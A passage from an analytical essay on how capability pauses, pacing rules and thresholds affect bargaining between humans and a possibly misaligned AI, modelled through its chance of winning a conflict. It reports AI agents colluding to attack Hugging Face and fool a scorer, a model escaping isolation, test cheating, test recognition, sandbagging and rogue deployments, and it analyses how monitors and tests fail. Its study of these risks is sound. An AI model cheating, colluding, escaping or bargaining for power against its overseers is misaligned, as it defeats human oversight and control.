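| Training runs | More chips, better methods, more copies of existing models | OpenAI's August pause |
| Use of new models for AI research | Training, and research with older models | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Public release | Training and internal use of stronger models | OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Chip production | Better methods and fuller use of existing chips | The MIRI draft treaty's limit on new chips |
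| Research into training methods | More chips and larger training runs | The MIRI draft treaty's research restrictions |

A halt to public releases probably does the least. It keeps a model out of customers' systems, but the company can keep training and using stronger models internally, where Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, seems to expect pauses of this kind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outsiders would then find p harder to estimate.

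Pauses also differ in what ends them. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The end of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 depended on safeguards. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a slowdown, the United States and China agree to halt at AI that outperforms the best human experts. They can extend the halt indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

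If a pause has a fixed end date, the restart is easy to predict. This helps the two sides write terms for the period after it, but the weakening side also knows how long it has to act. If a pause ends only when better safeguards are ready, p may rise less at the restart, though the AI side may not know when the restart will come. A pause that depends on an agreement can end suddenly if one party withdraws.

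A deal signed during a pause has to hold after the restart, whatever ends the pause. With d = 0.2, a restart that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the minimum the AI side will accept, from 0.08 to 0.24 of the stake. Humans can foresee this when they sign, so a deal that covers only the pause gives them little reason not to act before the restart.

### The restart jump

Suppose a government halts only training runs, for one year. At the low end of the estimates discussed earlier, the computation available for training would grow fivefold in that year, and efficiency threefold. If developers used all of these gains as soon as the halt ended, their first run would have 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute of the last run before the halt. Anthropic's first policy required new tests at every fourfold increase, and this jump would cover nearly two such increases. These figures are an illustration,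 not a published forecast.

Longer halts build up much larger jumps, and short ones hardly matter:

| Length of halt | Jump if only training runs stop | In fourfold steps | Jump if chip growth also stops | In fourfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1x | 0.07 | 1.04x | 0.03 |
| Six weeks | 1.4x | 0.22 | 1.1x | 0.09 |
| One year | 15x | 1.95 | 3x | 0.79 |
| Two years | 225x | 3.9 | 9x | 1.6 |

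Suppose, as in the example about compute caps, that p starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 with each fourfold step, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. The largest tolerable shift over one year is then about 0.27. A one-year halt followed by a jump of just under 0.2 stays within that limit, provided that growth then stops, but the jump after a halt of more than about 16 months exceeds it.

A pause does not make AI systems stronger on any given date than they would have been without it. But it removes the intermediate models that people could have tested, and the chances to renegotiate after each one. Just before development restarts, humans face in one step the shift in power that would otherwise have come in several.

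At these growth rates, 15x is an upper estimate. Researchers need experiments to find better training methods, and the benefits of some methods may only show up in large runs, which the halt forbids. Investors may also fund fewer chips for companies that cannot train new models, and a company that has rented its spare chips to customers may be unable to take them all back at once. But the growth rates could be too low. With efficiency gains of 6x a year, the same calculation gives a 30x jump.

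A staged restart would remove the jump. Regulators could allow one fourfold rise, test the resulting model, and wait six months before allowing another. That schedule permits sixteenfold growth each year, barely more than the fifteenfold growth in available effective compute, so companies would still have between one and two unused fourfold steps years later. Anyone who abandoned the schedule could use them immediately. Stopping chip growth during the pause would shrink this reserve. After a year, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain, which is less than one step. If research into better methods stopped too, almost nothing would accumulate.

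### The dispute over accumulated computing power

Kokotajlo takes this reserve of computing power very seriously. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines countries agreeing to stop just before AI can improve itself, and the agreement later collapsing. They would resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so everything would happen faster than if they had never stopped. If computing power grew fivefold a year, a pause would have to last about 1.4 years for a tenfold increase and 2.9 years for a hundredfold increase.

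Plan A includes ways to destroy data centres built after the agreement. The United States and China could each hold kill switches for the other's new centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy the buildings without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

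The case for accepting some accumulation depends on what people could do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

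Safeguard research during a pause could outweigh the jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. In the earlier example, safeguards that fail half the time cut the AI side's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.1. If the restart raises its chance without safeguards to 0.6, its chance with safeguards rises to 0.3. If researchers have halved the failure rate during the pause, it rises only to 0.15.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one compares worlds at the same date or at the same level of AI capability. On any given date, a world that paused has AI systems no more powerful than it would have had without the pause. But when it reaches a given level of capability, such as automating AI research, it has more chips than it would have had at that level without the pause, so the next rise in p could be much faster. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore a good reason to control chips or plan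 the restart, but a weak reason to avoid pausing. He wants a slowdown lasting into the 2030s, and doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI.

### The pauses of 2026

Two events led to OpenAI's August pause. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

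The two-week halt covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI planned to deploy. Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. The company paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

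That month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It did pause some of its higher-risk training environments in August. Such a pause can leave most of a company's training unaffected.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and OpenAI later said that it had used the time for safety and security work at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) reports that the pause began on 20 September, after a model broke out of its isolated environment and reached the internet, and that it also covered these models' use of tools. The SnipVote page consists of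 AI-written news summaries, so it is a weak source for details.

The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but this stopped only a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that the company had released version 6.2 of both Astra and Sol by late November, so work on its leading models had evidently resumed by then. Skipping a version may also have made the next step larger for customers.

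Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

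UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay. Such research causes the jump in capabilities when a pause ends, though six weeks is too short for much to build up.

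Outsiders could not check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. In October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock market listing, and it released two new models on 9 November. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but it doesn't show how much later the next model will arrive.

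These pauses delayed development by weeks, and none set a ceiling or a maximum step. In the table of restart jumps, a two-week halt builds up an extra 11% of effective compute and a six-week halt about 37%, both far below a fourfold step. The pauses probably affected p mainly through the safeguards that the companies added. Better isolation and monitoring can lower p even if the next model arrives almost on time, but outsiders can't easily judge how much these measures lowered it.

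OpenAI's August and September pauses were also reactions to dangerous behaviour or capabilities that had already appeared. An AI system considering a deal could count on a company to stop for a while if something went wrong, but not to stop before the next rise in power. According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, but the company alone decides when to end it.

### From pausing to pacing

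Several proposals since July 2026 would replace emergency stops with a slower pace that developers share. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world lacks such tools and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

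Governments can already delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. These measures restrict who can use a model but do little to control when a company trains the next one.

In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

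Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet. His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

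- Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

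Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His essay gives no figure for an acceptable rate of growth, so the parties to a deal could not tell from the plan alone how large a rise in p to expect.

OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Agreement between governments looked much less likely. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies, which have intellectual property to protect, have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests.

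In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait as an experiment. That month, according to The Straits Times, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

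The earlier example of AI-run research, in which each model doubles the speed of research and the next model takes eight months at human speed, gives a sense of what such waits would do:

| Wait before a new model can help with research | Month in which the fifth model is finished |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| 14 days | 16.4 |
| 60 days | 19.0 |
| 90 days | 20.4 |
| Nine months | 26.8 |

The 14-day wait delays the fifth model by less than a month, even though the four waits before it add up to nearly two, because research continues with older models in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities, so the waits would total 12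 weeks at most. He seems right that 14 days is too short, although a working two-week rule would at least let companies practise keeping a new model out of capability research. The rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability work.

A gentler scheme would gradually lengthen the time between public releases. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers first agree to delay their next frontier model by two weeks, then add two weeks to the minimum interval after every release until it reaches a ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review. Compliance would be fairly easy to check because release dates are public, although the parties would still have to agree on which models count. The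 post compares this to arms control treaties that reduced arsenals over years, and argues that companies would accept it more readily than a sudden stop because each would give up little at a time.

A company that releases a model every four weeks would go from 13 releases a year to about five in the first year, and would reach the 24-week interval after almost three years. But this limits only the pace of releases. If effective compute kept growing fifteenfold a year, each new model would have about 1.2 times as much as the one before at four-week intervals, and about 3.5 times as much at 24-week intervals. The public would see fewer but larger steps unless training also slowed, and the company could use its unreleased models throughout.

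The post lists as an advantage that participants could shorten the intervals between releases again if an outsider didn't keep to the slower pace. That flexibility may make the scheme easier to join, but if the intervals were shortened, several companies could release stronger models they had been holding back, all within a few weeks. This would be another restart jump, under a deal that had relied on slow releases.

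## Whether thresholds measure power or only test scores

A developer that promises to take small steps needs some way to measure them. What matters for a deal is p, the AI side's chance of winning a conflict, which nobody can observe before a conflict happens. Developers instead count the computation used to train a model, or test what the model can do, and infer how dangerous it has become. They assume that more training computation leads to higher test scores, that a model with higher scores is more capable outside the test, and that a more capable model would be harder to defeat. These assumptions are roughly right over several years, but a limit on step size works only if they also hold from one model to the next.

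### From computation to a score

Better training methods raise scores without extra computation, so a compute cap does not block these gains. The same model's score also depends on how much computation it uses while working on the test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of this computation. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

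Testers have to choose one limit on how much text a model can process. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt at its standard hacking tasks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle.

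### Four readings of the same year

Between August 2025 and September 2026, AI seemed to advance at very different speeds depending on which of four measures was used. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated cyberattack, requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. OpenAI's cyber rating is the company's own judgement of whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

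| Yardstick | Change during the period |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rose about 16 points a year, close to its trend |
| ARC-AGI-3, best score | From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months |
| AISI's 32-step attack | From never finished to finished in 6 of 10 runs |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | From High to Critical |

This was an ordinary year by Epoch's index, but a rule requiring a stop at every ten-point rise in ARC-AGI-3 would have made developers stop six times in six months. OpenAI's rating has two levels with no measured distance between them, so it cannot show the size of a step.

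Part of the disagreement comes from how each measure scores performance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. The gap looks much smaller when measured by average steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. When a task has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, independently, finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 98.4% per step, it finishes about 60%.

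The six successes in ten attempts came from a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI points out that large gains do not always require a new model release, so a rule that applies only to new models could miss them. With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% could plausibly produce six successes.

ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem, which is that its scores depend on the software used with the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with special software that rival developers cannot use. If ARC-AGI-3 scores followed the S-shaped curve that Epoch's index assumes, changing the software would add slightly more capability than the whole rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. This calculation is fragile because tiny score differences near 0% and 100% change the result a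 lot, but it suggests that the choice of software can matter as much as months of progress. An AI system in a real conflict would use the best software it could get, so the higher score may be more relevant to p.

Experts also disagree about whether the recent gains are unusual. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sees no sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Both may be right, because the tests cover different skills. AISI's estimate is also uncertain for the longest tasks, because it is based on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

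### Cheating, test recognition and tests that run out

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

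| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 18 months of progress. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

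METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for estimating how much honest work a model can do, but it seems less sensible for estimating p, because a model that finds an unintended way around a test may use similar skills to get around a developer's safeguards. When AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in hacking tests, all five tried it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

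Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, but warned that a future model with far fewer such incidents might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

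A limit gives both the company and the model a reason to keep test scores low. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train models to underperform on tests of AI research so that a regulator would not tighten the rules. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks to bring out any hidden ability. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Keeping some benchmarks private would also make the tests harder to game.

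Even honest tests soon stop being difficult. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a tougher network called Zero Energy, and the first models tested on it solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Such results rank the models without showing how far apart they are. The two Astra models still differed in time and cost, with a median run taking 42.6 hours and costing $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Speed could matter a great deal for p, because it determines how long defenders have to notice an attack.

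The tests that remain difficult are often hard to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve on work that a computer can check, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

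Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle in practice. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Test scores can therefore be too low, as they are under AISI's token limit, or too high, as they can be when tasks are tidy and checkable.

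### Has AI research doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress requires measuring speed, which is harder still. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This share doesn't show how much faster research became. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up the work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times that month, but this estimate did not establish a sustained doubling.

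METR's November study of Anthropic came closer. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already. The central estimate supports her, but the lower end of the interval is well short of a doubling. Outsiders cannot weigh all the evidence because Anthropic removed some key findings from the published version, including the analysis of what might hold progress back.

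The answer also depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear once one adds the models Anthropic uses internally. A public index can therefore look steady while power is shifting faster inside a company, which is where a deal between the company and its own model would have to hold.

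### Equal steps in capability, unequal steps in power

Even a perfect measure of capability would not give p, because, as Goldstein observes, no obvious rule turns a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Goldstein expects a conflict between humans and AI systems to be largely digital. AI systems would make decisions much faster than people, and they often behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their tests.

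An invented example shows how much this matters for a limit on steps. Let x be the AI side's strength minus the human side's, measured in points on some reliable scale, and suppose that

p = 1/(1 + exp(−x/5)).

When the two sides are equally strong, x is 0 and p is 0.5. The curve is S-shaped, so p changes slowly when one side is far ahead and quickly when the sides are evenly matched.

| Change in x | p before | p after | Increase in p |
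|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to −15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| −15 to −10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| −10 to −5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| −5 to 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

All five steps are the same size in x, but the step from −5 to 0 adds about eight times as much to p as the step from −20 to −15. If the largest tolerable shift in p is 0.05, a deal could survive the step from −20 to −15 and fail at the next. To keep each increase in p to 0.05, a developer would have to shrink its steps from about seven points at x = −20 to about one point at x = −5. A long run of harmless steps is therefore weak evidence that another step of the same size will be harmless.

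Testers would also need to know where on the curve a step falls. Suppose they measure a five-point step correctly but believe the AI side is ten points weaker, relative to humans, than it is. They expect the step to run from −15 to −10 and add 0.07 to p, but it actually runs from −5 to 0 and adds 0.23.

The real relationship may be quite different and may include sudden jumps. But p has to stay between 0 and 1, so equal steps can't keep adding the same amount of power forever.

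### Copies, access and human defences

Most capability tests measure one agent at a time, but a developer can run thousands. If one attempt to break out has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same model probably share weaknesses, so their attempts would not be fully independent, and an early failure could alert the defenders. Still, the number of copies can greatly change the chance of a breakout without changing any test score.

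Copies can also work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation in which some agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. One agent coordinated much of the effort and handed out assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results the group could use.

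Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and a test of any single agent would have missed this. But they were not especially well informed, since they spent much of their effort trying to fool a check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. Wijk and colleagues also had incomplete records and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. The incident is good evidence that coordination can add to power, but it can't be used to work out how much coordination adds to p.

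A model's access to computers and data matters too. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, but a model that writes code for its own developer may start with much more access. METR studied this problem at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running without permission), but could not have made them highly robust against an active effort to shut them down. The URIBurner page is a weak source because it seems to be a machine-written summary, and the study predates Astra. But this kind of assessment is closer to p than a benchmark score is, because it accounts for what people could do in response.

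AISI's simulated networks largely leave out that response. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy adds automatic protection on each machine, but no people or AI systems respond to an attack. AISI also had to turn off one important Windows security feature, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI expects that better supporting software or a larger budget would improve the models' results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

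In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His assessment is fair, and it leaves p for an attack on a well-guarded AI company very uncertain.

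Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, separates two skills that a single rating combines. Irregular found a sharp increase in Astra's overall cyber capability, but its score for evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently does not mean the same thing in every test. The step from Sol to Astra might have raised p considerably if a conflict with a developer depended mainly on finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly at all if it depended mainly on staying unnoticed.

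### Why imperfect thresholds can still help

Thresholds have practical advantages over measuring p itself. Developers can set them years in advance, and outsiders can check at least roughly when a model crosses one. The first reliable evidence about p might come from the conflict that the threshold was supposed to prevent. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark as a precise measure, but it finds rapid growth across different models, methods and independent data.

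A threshold used as a ceiling can also tolerate a fairly large error. On the S-shaped curve, p stays below 0.05 while x is below about −15. If testers might be wrong by ten points about the balance of strength, they can set the ceiling at −25 and still keep p below 0.05. To protect a limit on step size in the same way, testers would have to assume they are always on the steepest part of the curve, where each point adds about 0.05. Developers could then advance only one point at a time, even when humans were far ahead.

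A threshold that tracked power badly might still help if both sides recognised it. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling, who argued that limits in war often hold because they are conspicuous, even when their exact position is somewhat arbitrary. A river or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can work this way. Humans and an AI system could similarly treat a test result as the point at which they stop or renegotiate, without agreeing on p. But they would have to read the result the same way, so a time horizon estimated at somewhere between 11 and 270 hours would make a poor threshold.

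### Contests and estimates of risk

Goldstein suggests better tests of skills that matter in a military conflict, and war games involving AI systems. A contest between attackers and defenders seems more promising than a fixed test because it measures both sides at once. If human defences improved as fast as AI attackers did, the attackers' win rate would stay the same, and so would p.

Some early contests only compared AI and human teams on the same puzzles. In April 2025, the security training company Hack The Box held one in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, matching 403 human teams, but the human teams did far better on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Models have since finished a 32-step attack, so that result is mostly of historical interest.

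In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first without a defender and then with an AI defender that could strengthen the machines and respond to intrusions. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defence reduced the attacker's success from 100% to zero. On a military-style network, adding a defender reduced the number of machines taken from all 16 to zero. On a company network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

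The attacker's capability stayed the same throughout, but its chance of winning sometimes fell from near certainty to zero. The outcome also depended on which model was defending. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but failed to change login credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had taken with no defender.

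Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect such contests to remain useful because attackers and defenders both benefit from better models. If both sides also benefited in a real conflict, p might rise much more slowly than capability. But that would require AI defenders that stay loyal to humans, and people most need a deal with a misaligned system when they cannot be sure of that loyalty. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics, which has an interest in showing that AI defenders work. Contests against human teams, or against human teams helped by weaker and more trusted models, would be a better guide to p.

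Telling a true win rate of 10% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 350 contests per model. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, the attacker's side would cost about $59,000 per model, which a large developer could easily afford. Finding enough human defenders would be much harder. A model might also recognise the exercise and deliberately underperform, and a hacking contest would not measure other sources of power, such as money or influence over people. A regulator could run cheap tests first and hold contests only for steps that look large on at least one of the yardsticks.

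The AI Futures Project would prefer to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Unlike a benchmark, assessors could take into account the number of copies of an AI, what it has access to, and the safeguards around it. But the project acknowledges that the estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors to report low numbers, and that a government could misuse the system against a company it disliked.

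For a deal with an AI system, the assessors would also have to separate the chance that it attacks from the chance that it would win if it did. A 1% risk could come from a system that has a 10% chance of attacking and would win 10% of the time, or from one that has a 2% chance of attacking and would win half the time. A regulator would treat the two systems alike, but the second could demand five times as much in a deal.

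## Who is bound by a limit and how an AI system would see it

In Powell's model, the two sides divide a stake while the balance of power changes on its own. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why the rising side doesn't offer to become less powerful. He found that if two sides can negotiate over the sources of power, a power shift never leads to war, however large or fast it is.

### Giving up power to keep the peace

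In each of the model's two periods, one side proposes how to divide a territory of size 1 and a separate stock of resources, such as weapons. The other side accepts or goes to war. Territory is valuable in itself, but resources matter only because a side's share of them sets its chance of winning a war in the next period. That chance changes smoothly with the share, from 0 for a side with no resources to 1 for a side with all of them.

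The rising side can therefore give up resources now, which lowers what it can demand later. In the first worked example, humans fight if p is about to rise from 0.1 to 0.4, but not if it will stop at 0.3. The AI side could give up enough computing power to stop at 0.3 and still get three times what it could expect from fighting immediately. Neither side has to trust a promise about later terms, because the AI side would be too weak to force terms that favor it more.

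Chadefaux's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and planned a fleet "second to none". In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The agreement included scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Contemporaries saw it largely as a way to restrain the fast-growing American fleet.

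The European Coal and Steel Community is a closer parallel to a compute cap. France, West Germany and other countries set it up in 1951 to put two essential inputs to war under joint control. Its High Authority could fine members but could not physically enforce the agreement. Chadefaux thinks monitoring was useful anyway, because it would give early warning if a country began to break the rules.

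These cases show that rising states sometimes accept limits. They are weaker evidence that the limits prevented wars, since Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace without a treaty. Chadefaux adds that many states quietly hold back from building up their forces, so historians see fewer bargains over power than actually happen. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain peace whether or not anyone negotiated.

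### Where the result breaks down

A third party can make bargaining over power fail, because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others. Chadefaux finds that when one state faces two neighbours, in a simplified case without alliances, war can follow even though all three can bargain over power. Similarly, a developer that holds back its models loses ground to its rivals, and a model that gave up computing power to reassure its own developer would be weaker against other companies' models.

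Domestic politics can also undermine an agreement. In 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi. The army and many right-wing politicians saw his signing of a follow-up naval agreement as treason. Even if a leader survives such opposition, a successor may abandon the agreed disarmament schedule. Companies replace their chief executives and governments lose elections, but the AI side may change faster than either, because each new model could have different aims from the one that made the deal.

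Sources of power that come only in large pieces can also lead to war, as in Fearon's model. Chadefaux explains that the rising side must then give up either too little to reassure its rival or so much that it becomes vulnerable itself. An AI system able to copy itself onto outside computers might face that choice.

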